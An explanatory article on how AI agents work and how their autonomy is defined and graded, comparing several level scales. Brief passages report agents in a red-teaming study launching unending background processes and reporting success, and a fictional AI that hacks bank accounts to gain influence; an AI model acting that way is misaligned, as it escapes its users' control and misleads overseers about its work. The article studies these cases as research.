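# Measuring the autonomy of AI agents in acting and in choosing

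## AI agents and what it means for them to be autonomous

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over several steps. It can run code, send an email or buy a ticket itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer. An agent's autonomy is, roughly, how far it can do this without a person, and researchers and AI companies have begun trying to measure it.

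There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents definitions from two companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which the language model directs its own process and tool use. For its study of agents in use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic adopted a simpler definition, which counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. The simpler definition suits measurement better because it includes systems that ask permission at every step. Those systems belong at the bottom of an autonomy scale, and a definition that requires independence would exclude them.

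### How an agent works

By itself, a language model can only take in text and produce text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a command line, a file editor, a web search or an email account. It also needs ordinary software to carry messages between the model, the tools and the person. Engineers call this software orchestration code, a "harness" or a "scaffold".

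*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The orchestration code combines the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action outside the model, such as listing the files in a folder. The orchestration code, not the model, runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model can then make another tool call. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

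The agent plans, acts, observes the result and plans again. The planning may be explicit, as in Codex, which gives its model a tool for writing and updating a task plan, or it may just be choosing the next tool call based on the last result.

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, illustrates this cycle with a small job. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains program code, and the tests are short programs that check it. The model asks to run the tests, and three fail. It asks to read two files, the code and its tests, and then to edit the code and run the tests again. All the tests now pass, and the model reports the fix to the user in a sentence. The user named none of these five tool calls in the one-line request.

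A turn is the work an agent does between a human input and the next point at which it stops, so the whole repair took one turn. If the user then asks for something more, a second turn begins. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram, gets it, and replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. Both turns belong to the same session, which is the whole exchange between person and agent. Bolin mentions that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls.

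The industry uses the word "turn" in two ways. In Anthropic's programming guide, a turn is one pass through the loop, so the test repair took four turns. GitHub's *The agent loop* also uses the word for a single call to the model. Anthropic's research on autonomy instead times turns in a longer sense, in which the whole test repair is one turn, and "turn" has that longer sense from here on. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent records at the University of Washington, avoids the ambiguity by calling one model call an "agent step" and the longer stretch a "request". Anyone comparing published counts should check which sense each one uses, since the same job can count as one turn or four.

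The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the orchestration code has to resend the history each time. When the history grows too long for the model to take in, the code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. An agent that has worked for a long time may therefore be working without an instruction its user gave it at the start.

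Every action the model takes is also a request, which the orchestration code can delay or block. This lets a developer control the agent from outside the model. The developer can let certain tools run without approval, block others, or make calls wait until a person approves them. When someone refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as if it were the tool's output, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The developer can also cap the number of passes through the loop, again from outside the model. A cap of two would have stopped the test repair before the agent edited anything.

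### Operating without a person

The common definition of autonomy is the degree to which a system operates without human involvement, though published versions differ slightly. Anthropic uses the word to mean "the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from robotics, where autonomy is the ability to run for a long period without a human operator. It defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which the agent is designed to operate without user involvement, which includes anything from direct control to light supervision. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats the capacity to act without external direction or control as the core of autonomy.

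A researcher using Anthropic's definition would look at what an agent does in use. One using Feng and colleagues' would look at what its makers intended, and one using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's would look at what it is able to do. There is no reason to expect the three to match for any given agent.

The definitions also differ over whose involvement reduces an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, the chatbot passes a request to a specialised medical agent, and the chatbot is then that agent's user. If the chatbot checked every step the medical agent took and no human checked any, the agent would have little autonomy on their definition but a great deal on one that mentions only humans. The second answer is the useful one for questions about human oversight.

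Under any of these definitions, autonomy is a relation between an agent, a person and a task, so it cannot be determined from the model alone. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action manually, which could mean five approvals in the test repair example. If the user switches on automatic approval, the same model makes the same five tool calls with no manual approvals.

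Feng and colleagues use a thought experiment to compare agents that have the same model, tools, computer and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In one design, the user does the planning and searching, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. In another, the agent plans a literature review, works through it over a long period, and comes back to ask the user which areas deserve deeper reading. They conclude that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, and they grade designs by the role left to the user.

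That is a developer's view, and it probably overstates the developer's influence. Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design. For example, a user can closely watch an agent designed to run alone, and a model can stop to ask a question when nothing requires it to. The task matters as well, since an agent that could safely run alone on a simple, well-defined job might need constant help with a vague one. Claude's autonomy can therefore be assessed only for a particular product, user and task.

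### Automation, capability and agency

Few writers on agents would call a script that runs the same tests every midnight fully autonomous, even though it runs without people. The script doesn't choose its own steps, because its author fixed them all beforehand. This is automation, in which the person's involvement comes earlier. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish agents that execute predefined workflows from agents that act independently, and they expect the first kind to need less oversight. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell and colleagues, likewise notes that many modern agents analyse novel situations and take actions that nobody defined in advance. In the test repair, for example, nobody had specified that the agent should read two files after three failures.

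Autonomy in acting and autonomy in choosing are easy to confuse in practice. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while small errands on a person's behalf, such as making restaurant reservations, averaged around 3 to 4. Sending reminders sounds much like the midnight script, so its high rating seems to reflect the absence of a person more than how much there was to decide.

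Capability is what an agent can do successfully when it is free to try. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can work alone on simple tasks. They grant that capability may influence autonomy, and it probably does, since few people leave an agent alone with work it keeps getting wrong. But the influence is too weak for a measure of one to serve as a measure of the other. They also observe that the usual benchmarks concentrate on how accurately an agent completes tasks by itself. Because these tests exclude the user by design, a rising score is evidence of capability but doesn't show how much autonomy users allow the agent in practice.

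Writers disagree about what agency is. Feng and colleagues define it as the capacity to form an intention to act and to carry the action out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, since some people deny that software can intend anything. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do so little. Yet it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application, processing large volumes of calculations unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

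The two agents in this example differ in the range of their tools, and intention plays little part in the difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call something close to this "efficacy", meaning an agent's power to perceive and affect its environment. They treat autonomy as one component of agency, along with efficacy, complexity of goals and generality, whereas Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as properties that can be adjusted separately.

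The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, by contrast distinguishes autonomy from agency in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). According to a trade-press account, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD defines autonomy as a system's capacity to act without direct human involvement. Agency also requires forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. A thermostat or a basic self-driving vehicle has autonomy without agency because it can operate independently but cannot reason about goals.

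The calculator agent has about the same degree of agency on both accounts, but the agent with many tools does not. Its wide choice of tools gives it more agency in Feng and colleagues' sense. Tools alone would give it none in the OECD's sense, which depends entirely on whether the agent forms goals.

It is not obvious when an agent has goals of its own. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that solving problems already requires the capacity to identify and start on plans and sub-goals that serve the end result. The test-fixing agent had to find out which tests were failing before it could fix anything, and no one gave it that sub-goal. If sub-goals count, almost any working agent has some agency in the OECD's sense, and the contrast with autonomy is much weaker. The test-fixing agent has no agency if only final goals count, because its user supplied the goal. This second reading keeps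 agency clearly distinct from autonomy, and it leaves three things that can occur separately: acting unattended, settling choices, and having goals of one's own.

### Why people want a measure

The first reason is risk. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* reviews agent products and research and reports that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy, because users give up control. This is plausible as a general tendency, but risk depends on what a system can affect as well as on who is supervising it. The unsupervised calculator, for example, is almost harmless. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. A measure of autonomy can therefore help estimate risk, but it is not enough on its own.

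The more direct use of measuring autonomy is oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that if regulators don't distinguish degrees of autonomy, they may hold very different agents to the same standards, which would burden some needlessly and leave others with too little supervision. When they wrote, the field had no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy.

Autonomy also raises the question of who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit et al., 2023) describes a case in which an agent makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The company that deployed the agent could have blocked it from acting without explicit approval, the user could have declined to give purchasing authority to a system known not to be fully reliable, and the airline could have required a human's consent before taking the order. Each can blame the others,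 and in the worst case the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the mistake. A record of which steps the agent took alone, and who had allowed it to, would at least give them better evidence to argue from.

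## Acting, deciding and preferring as three forms of autonomy

Suppose an office asks an AI agent to buy new laptops. To assess the agent's autonomy, someone could ask whether it places the order without a person's approval, who picks the laptop, or whose standards make one laptop better than another. The answers can differ for a single purchase, so each question needs its own term. Action autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person's approval or intervention. Decision autonomy is how far the agent, rather than a person, chooses among options. Preference autonomy is how far the goals and standards used to rank those options come from the agent rather than from the people directing it.

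### Four stages of automation

Engineers separated acting from deciding well before anyone built agents on language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing that decision. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. In the laptop job, the agent might collect prices and specifications, work out what each machine would cost per year of use, leave the choice to the office manager, and then place the order. Automation would be low for selecting the decision and high for the other three functions.

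The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this choice was important because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An office manager who used to compare laptops and now approves an agent's pick does a different job, even though the agent still needs a person's approval to buy.

Implementing a decision corresponds to action autonomy, and selecting a decision corresponds to decision autonomy. Preference autonomy has no counterpart in the model because none of the four functions is to set the goal.

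*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction within an agent's software, using a customer refund as its example. When the language model writes "process the refund", the text is only information. The decision comes when a planning component adopts that text as the next step of its plan, and the action comes when the software calls a tool with credentials that can move money. Each event can have its own control. But if the software passes the model's text straight to the tool as a command, all three happen at once, and the book holds that such a system has no governance at all. That seems too harsh, since a spending limit on the tool would still be a control of sorts. But the design does create a problem for measurement, because the system's log contains only one event, and an observer would need two to tell choosing from acting.

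### Three laptop purchases

In one version of the purchase, the agent compares the machines on sale, picks a model and fills in the order, and a person clicks "buy". The agent has a lot of decision autonomy and little action autonomy. The person still decides whether to go ahead, and can take back part of the choice by checking the order against two alternatives. Clicking without reading the order leaves the whole choice to the agent, but the click looks the same in a log.

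In another version, a person specifies the laptop model, the shop and the price, and the agent buys it without asking for approval. This agent has a lot of action autonomy and very little decision autonomy, much like the midnight test script. A scale based only on how few approvals an agent needs would rank it above the agent that chose the laptop and waited for a person to approve the purchase.

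Suppose the agent keeps favouring a brand that nobody in the office asked for. It could do this whether or not a person has to click "buy", so the brand preference is separate from action autonomy. The preference may be the agent's own, but the developer may instead have told the agent to favour that brand, or the agent may have inferred from earlier orders that the office likes it.

The office may also have wanted the brand but failed to say so. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that even an agent with no preferences of its own can make choices that depart from what people want, because people cannot fully put their preferences into words. The study compared two ways of conveying preferences to an AI agent, a written prompt and a record of the person's past choices. About half the subjects conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did better with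 the prompt, and for the remaining quarter the two worked equally well. If instructions are often this incomplete, an unrequested brand is weak evidence of preference autonomy.

An agent can have one form of autonomy without the others, but in practice the three probably don't vary independently. If the specified laptop sells out while nobody is available, the agent has to choose a substitute or stop. An agent that works alone for a long time on an open-ended job will face many such choices, so high action autonomy will tend to come with some decision autonomy. Decision autonomy is less likely to lead to action autonomy, because an agent can choose every item on a shopping list and still leave all the buying to a person.

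### The same words for different things

Published work uses these terms in conflicting ways. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which scores agents by inspecting their code, defines "decision autonomy" as an AI system's ability to "implement decisions without human oversight". By this definition, the agent that bought the specified laptop has plenty of decision autonomy, although a person made nearly all the decisions.

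The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) grades systems by "action autonomy level", its term for almost the same thing. The levels differ only in what a person must do, or may do, before the system's output takes effect. Even at the lowest level, the system produces a recommendation or other output, which a person can ignore. The scale therefore measures who controls the execution but not who made the choice.

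Official definitions don't settle whether autonomy means deciding independently or acting independently. Cihon and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulators focusing on decision autonomy, but the passage they quote concerns "independence of actions from human involvement". The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the two, defining a high-autonomy agent as one that "decides and executes on its own" and a low-autonomy agent as one that pauses often for approval. The agent that picks a laptop and waits for a person to click fits neither description well, since it makes the decision alone but needs a person to carry it out.

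Older work on software agents gives autonomy another meaning. In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Sanchis (2007) proposes a form of "decisional autonomy" that requires an agent to choose between several policies nondeterministically, so that the same inputs can lead to different choices. He built a program that moved between computers on a network. One part selected a way of travelling by fixed rules, and another could override that selection at random. Sanchis argued that the random part protected the agent from recurring commands, and that without it the agent would be a simple program. This form of autonomy is closer to unpredictability than to control over a decision. A laptop-buying agent that always chose the cheapest suitable machine would lack it, and would gain some by occasionally drawing lots.

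From here on, any measure of approvals or interventions counts as a measure of action autonomy, whatever its makers call it. "Decision autonomy" refers only to who settles the choice, so what Cihon and colleagues call decision autonomy counts here as action autonomy.

"Preference autonomy" is a working term, and no settled metric has that name. Lassiter and Bent's survey of ways to evaluate agents lists several autonomy scales, which grade the tasks an agent performs or the roles that the agent and its user play, but not where the agent's preferences come from. Their section on goal-directed behaviour includes a closer measure, the "volition" score from Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which runs from 0, for a system that does nothing without a prompt, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed activity across contexts. This score mostly measures initiative, so an agent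 could score fairly high by launching long plans unprompted, even if all of them served its user's standards.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes "preference rigidity", meaning how consistently a system keeps its preferences and decision patterns across tasks. It treats this as separate from operating without continuous oversight and from persisting with a goal despite obstacles. An agent that insisted on the same laptop brand in every purchase would have rigid preferences, even if the developer had written the brand into its instructions. Rigidity therefore measures how stable a preference is but doesn't identify its source.

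Some earlier researchers focused on where an agent's goals come from. Sanchis reports that Luck and d'Inverno described autonomous agents as those that generate their own goals from their own motivations. This definition has no degrees, because an agent either can create a goal or cannot, so it is of little use for building a scale. It is also hard to say which motivations are an agent's own. The OECD framework describes a driverless car as autonomous in acting without supervision but not in how it recognises objects, because it relies on supervised learning for that. If learning from people's examples is enough to rule out autonomy, very few of today's agents could have any preference autonomy.

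### Two sessions with the same average

Combining action and decision autonomy into one number hides the difference between them. The figures below are invented for illustration. In each session the agent takes 20 actions, and the work involves 10 decisions.

| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions run without approval | 4 of 20 = 0.2 | 16 of 20 = 0.8 |
| Decisions made by the agent | 8 of 10 = 0.8 | 2 of 10 = 0.2 |
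| Average of the two shares | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two agents have the same average autonomy, but their users face different problems. In session A, a person approved 16 actions but made only two of the decisions. This person may have approved a plan they had never thought about, and more approval requests would do little to help. In session B, people made eight of the decisions, but nobody checked most of the actions. If the agent ordered 100 laptops where the manager had written 10, the order would probably go through, and one more approval step could prevent the mistake.

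Unequal weights don't solve the problem. Let *a* be the share of actions run without approval, *d* the share of decisions made by the agent, and *w* the weight on actions, so that the score is *wa* + (1 − *w*)*d*. With *w* = 0.7, session A scores 0.38 and session B scores 0.62. With *w* = 0.3, the scores swap. The choice of weight therefore determines which session is rated more autonomous, and any weight would still give some pairs of unlike sessions the same score. Researchers do build weighted scores, such as the one for supply chains in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026). These scores are much easier to interpret when their components are shown beside them.

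### How finely to count

The calculation assumed that each session contained 10 decisions, but every action contains small decisions, so the total depends on how finely someone counts. The agent that buys a named laptop from a named shop at a named price may still choose the delivery day, the payment card, whether to decline an extended warranty and which link to click. Suppose, again for illustration, that the person makes three decisions and the agent makes nine small ones. If only the model, shop and price count, the agent made none of the three decisions. If everything counts, it made 9 of 12, or 0.75, so an agent that merely followed orders seems to have made most of the decisions. A critic could go further and argue that acting and deciding are never really separate, because carrying out any action means settling many details.

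Counting actions raises the same difficulty. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several tools for retrieving information is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. They suggest the answer might depend on what kinds of action require approval. For example, a click that scrolls down a page and a click that spends the office's money both count as single actions.

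The best reply is to state the grain, the size of choice or action that counts as one, and keep it fixed. For office purchases, a rule might count a choice as a decision only if the options differ in what the office receives, how much it pays or whom it pays. Choosing whether to buy the extended warranty would then count as a decision, but choosing which link to click would not. To test whether the rule is clear enough to use, two people could apply it to the same log and compare their totals.

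A researcher could also base the units of counting on the agent's software. Following the separation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, each step that the planner adopts would count as one decision and each tool call as one action. This is easy to automate, but the counts depend on how the developer designed the tools. An agent with a "place order" tool buys a laptop in one action, while an agent that operates a web browser click by click might need thirty, so the two agents' shares of unapproved actions would not be comparable.

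It also helps to say what the autonomy is about. Sanchis describes a formula by Castelfranchi and Falcone in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. The laptop agent, for example, might be autonomous from the office manager about the brand but not about the budget. There is still no uniquely correct way to divide a task into decisions. A finance director and a security officer would list different decisions for the same purchase, and each could get a usable figure from their own list. The critic is right that the boundary is partly a convention, but a shared convention is enough for comparing agents.

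### How people assign causality

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whether people judge an AI differently when it chooses the means or the goal. In five online experiments, participants from the UK and the US read a fictional story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to hacking bank accounts. They then rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how far it caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved. A high score for the AI did not require a low one for the user.

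In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the "low agency" version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the "medium" version, the user asks it only to make money, and the AI chooses to hack. In the "high" version, the AI also sets the goal, having worked out that money could increase its influence in society. The rounded average ratings were as follows.

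| Version | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the means | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | User | User | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | User | AI | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | AI | AI | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI carries out the hack in all three versions, so its action autonomy hardly changes. Giving it the choice of means, in the medium version, raises its decision autonomy, and participants then judged the AI instead of the user to be the main cause. Giving it a goal of its own, in the high version, comes closest to adding preference autonomy, but this did not significantly change the causality ratings. Groups of about fifty people could miss a small effect, but the average ratings in the medium and high versions were less than three points apart.

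The low and medium versions differ in the user's guilt as well as in who decides, because the user orders a crime in the low version and makes an innocent request in the medium one. This difference in guilt probably explains much of the fall in the user's ratings. It explains the rise in the AI's causality score from 62 to 80 less naturally, although participants may have judged the two parties by comparison. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that people care about who decides and not about whose goal it is. A story with an equally innocent user in both versions would help to separate the effect of the user's guilt from the effect of who decides.

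The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave instructions to a person. In one case the AI chose both the goal and the means, telling the person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person obeyed. Participants rated the person's causality above 80 and the AI's at about 56. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, the person's rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to depart from its instructions. Whatever the reason, judgments of causality depend on whether the decider is human, so they cannot be used to measure decision autonomy.

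In the fourth experiment, a developer had either ignored worrying results from security tests or failed to run the tests. Participants gave the developer a large causal role and the user a smaller one than in the versions without a developer, especially when the user had asked only for money. Their ratings of the AI barely changed.

The last experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's causality higher than the language model's (78 versus 69). When the user had ordered the hack, the two ratings did not differ significantly (57 versus 52). Dividing the AI lowered the causality rating of the user who had asked only for money from 51 to 25, although the request was the same.

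## Levels of autonomy defined by the role left to people

Engineers have graded machines by autonomy for decades, usually on a scale of levels. These scales run from a person doing everything to the machine doing everything, with the person doing less at each level. Some scales for AI agents are based directly on ones engineers built for cars, and they have the same convenience and the same faults.

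### Submarines, cars and unmanned vehicles

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000 in roughly these terms.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
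| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

The levels don't all measure the same thing. From level 2 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the choosing. Levels 5 and 6 concern whether a person can stop it, and levels 7 to 9 concern how much it tells the person afterwards. An agent that picks a laptop and waits for a person to approve the purchase is at level 5. An agent that buys a laptop someone else specified and then reports the purchase is at level 7, although it chose almost nothing.

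Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. Level 1 adds one automated system to assist, and Level 2 combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. A Level 3 car handles every aspect of driving under certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no driver under specific conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none under any. Level 5 widens the range of conditions but doesn't change the person's role, since the driver already has nothing to do at Level 4 while the conditions hold.

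In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework that scores a robot separately on its independence from humans, the complexity of its mission and the difficulty of its environment. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone scores higher on independence than one that crosses rubble with occasional help from its operator, but lower on the other two axes because its task is easier. However, each axis needs its own tests, and anyone who wants a single ALFUS level has to decide how to weight the three scores. Together, the scores describe what the framework calls "contextual autonomous capability". As the word "capability" suggests, a high result reflects skill as well as freedom from supervision.

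### Current scales for AI

The OECD's scale is the shortest of the current ones. According to PPC Land's account of the OECD's 2026 paper, a system with no action autonomy makes recommendations, and a human decides whether to act on them. With low autonomy, the system proposes an action and proceeds only if a human approves. With medium autonomy, it acts unless a human steps in, and with high autonomy, it acts with no human involvement. Before the current wave of agents, an OECD presentation (2021) listed the same levels beside engineers' phrases for the human role: human support, human in the loop (a person must approve each action), on the loop (a person can step in to stop an action) and out of the loop (no person is involved).

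A later presentation by the OECD (2022) applies the scale to a credit-scoring system, which it rates medium, with a human on the loop. It lists a bank employee as the user and notes that there is no opting out. The human on the loop is presumably that employee, and the scale does not cover the loan applicant, who has more at stake.

Feng and colleagues grade agents by five roles that a user can play. The idea of a human-centred scale came partly from *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which ranks AI models by performance, generality and autonomy. The examples below describe products as they worked in June 2025.

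| Level | User's role | What distinguishes it | Controls the agent must offer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | User plans; agent helps when called on | Planning by the user; approval or a request before any action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; user can edit the agent's work or take it over | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
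| L3 | Consultant | Agent plans and does most tasks, asking for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4 | Approver | Agent involves the user only when it is stuck, the risk is high or it needs approval | Approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Devin, SWE Agent |
| L5 | Observer | Agent plans and does everything; user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

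The five versions of the research agent in their thought experiment illustrate the differences between levels. At L2, the agent hits a paywall and tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The L4 agent skips articles it can't open without telling the user, but it asks for a key when an analysis tool requires one. To settle the format of the final report, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while the L4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and only asks the user to confirm. The L4 user isn't consulted before the agent chooses but can still veto the choice, whereas the L5 user has no veto.

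Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to agents in general, and so does Mirsky (2025) in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*. Mirsky's paper is about AI teammates that should sometimes override an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to walk its handler into traffic. The table uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's word "principal" for whoever the agent acts for.

| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (A.0 to A.5) | Mirsky (L0 to L5) | Mirsky's example |
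|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Carries out a hard-coded task | Factory arm repeating fixed motions |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Supports what a person is doing | Grammar checker that suggests corrections |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control | Acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks | Robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles |
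| 3 | Does most tasks but needs input for critical determinations | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | Surgical robot that calls a surgeon for unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Acts alone continuously, but a person can override it | Warehouse robot inside a fenced facility |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Acts alone in all conditions | "Digital agronomist" that runs planting, irrigation and harvesting |

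Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 on their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and the Go-playing program AlphaGo at A.3, and Waymo's driverless car at A.4. AlphaGo chooses every move itself, but falls short of a higher level because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical faults. Claude 3.5 gets the same rating for carrying out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, though the two systems otherwise have little in common. The rating for ChatGPT-3.5 looks generous, since the system could only write text for someone else to use. On the OECD's scale it would have no action autonomy.

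Mirsky describes full autonomy, the top of the ladder, as a state in which an agent may generate and revise its own goals, which would be a form of preference autonomy. But the digital agronomist revises its strategies, and nothing in the example suggests that it has stopped pursuing good harvests. Every agent above L0 keeps a "persistent mission" that it is meant to serve. Mirsky notes that an L5 agent has no instructions left to override, so it could disobey only by rejecting the whole mission. Short of that, higher levels give an agent more freedom in how it pursues its mission, but don't let it choose a different one.

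### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose the coding agent that repaired the failing tests in auth.ts has two settings. In the first, it reads files and runs tests freely but needs approval before each edit. In the second, it also edits without approval while its user is at lunch, though the user can still interrupt it from a phone. The placements below follow the definitions as closely as they allow, but several could reasonably move by a level.

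| Scale | Asks before each edit | Edits without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 | 7 |
| SAE, by analogy | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| ALFUS | No single level | Human independence rises; the other two scores stay the same |
| OECD | Low | Medium |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | Between L4 and L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | A.4 |
| Mirsky | L2 | L2 or L4 |

In its first setting, the agent is one level above the bottom of the OECD's scale but at L4, one level below the top, on Feng and colleagues' scale. The OECD considers only who authorises actions, and a person authorises every edit. Feng and colleagues also consider who plans, and this user does no planning. The L4 rating is debatable, because they list approval before actions as one of the controls for L1. If the user can also edit auth.ts by hand, as programmers normally can, the agent has a feature of L2 as well.

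The second setting also fits their scale badly. An L4 agent must ask for approval before consequential actions, and this agent no longer asks. It doesn't fit L5 either, because an L5 agent's user can intervene only by switching it off, while this user can still send it a message. The OECD's rating of medium depends on somebody being able to step in, but a user who is eating lunch and not looking at the phone is out of the loop in practice, whatever the settings allow.

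Mirsky's scale gives the oddest result. Switching off approvals raises the agent to L4 if the test is whether a person can override it. But L3 is separated from L2 by whether the agent can recognize when to hand control back, and if that is the test, the agent stays at its previous level because changing a setting doesn't improve this ability.

### Why *Agents of Chaos* chose L2

That ambiguity has already turned up in practice. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted access to a command line. Shapira and colleagues placed the agents only at Mirsky's L2, despite their freedom.

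They reasoned that the agents acted alone on sub-tasks such as sending email, running commands and managing files. But an L3 agent must also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and pass control to a human before things go wrong, and getting stuck and waiting doesn't count. Their agents lacked what the paper calls a self-model, meaning a working grasp of their own limits. Some turned a passing conversational request into a permanent background process with nothing to end it, then reported success. In another case, an agent would keep using up memory with no sign of recognising that its machine might fail.

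The rating is open to dispute. The paper describes agents that answered routine email themselves and referred edge cases and suspicious messages to their owners, which sounds like L3. The argument for L2 therefore depends on the word "reliably", and the paper gives no figure for how often an agent must hand over correctly to qualify. Mirsky is also one of the paper's authors, so a misreading of the scale is unlikely, but the rating doesn't show whether outsiders would reach the same one.

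Shapira and colleagues later add that the agents took actions appropriate to L4 while operating with L2 levels of understanding. These two ratings are more informative than L2 alone because they separate how much the agents could do without a person from how well they could judge when they needed one. A reader who saw only "L2" might think the agents were something like a robot vacuum, even though the agents could install software and rewrite their own instructions.

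### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests and either issue the certificate or send the case back for revision. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, because it could create new situations in which the agent should ask for approval but might not. For example, the agent might gain the ability to alter a database.

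Developers building a system out of many agents could read one another's certificates to learn what mix of autonomy levels it contains. If every agent is L1, they all wait for instructions, whereas L5 agents on their own may hardly communicate, and the system as a whole is hard to steer or audit.

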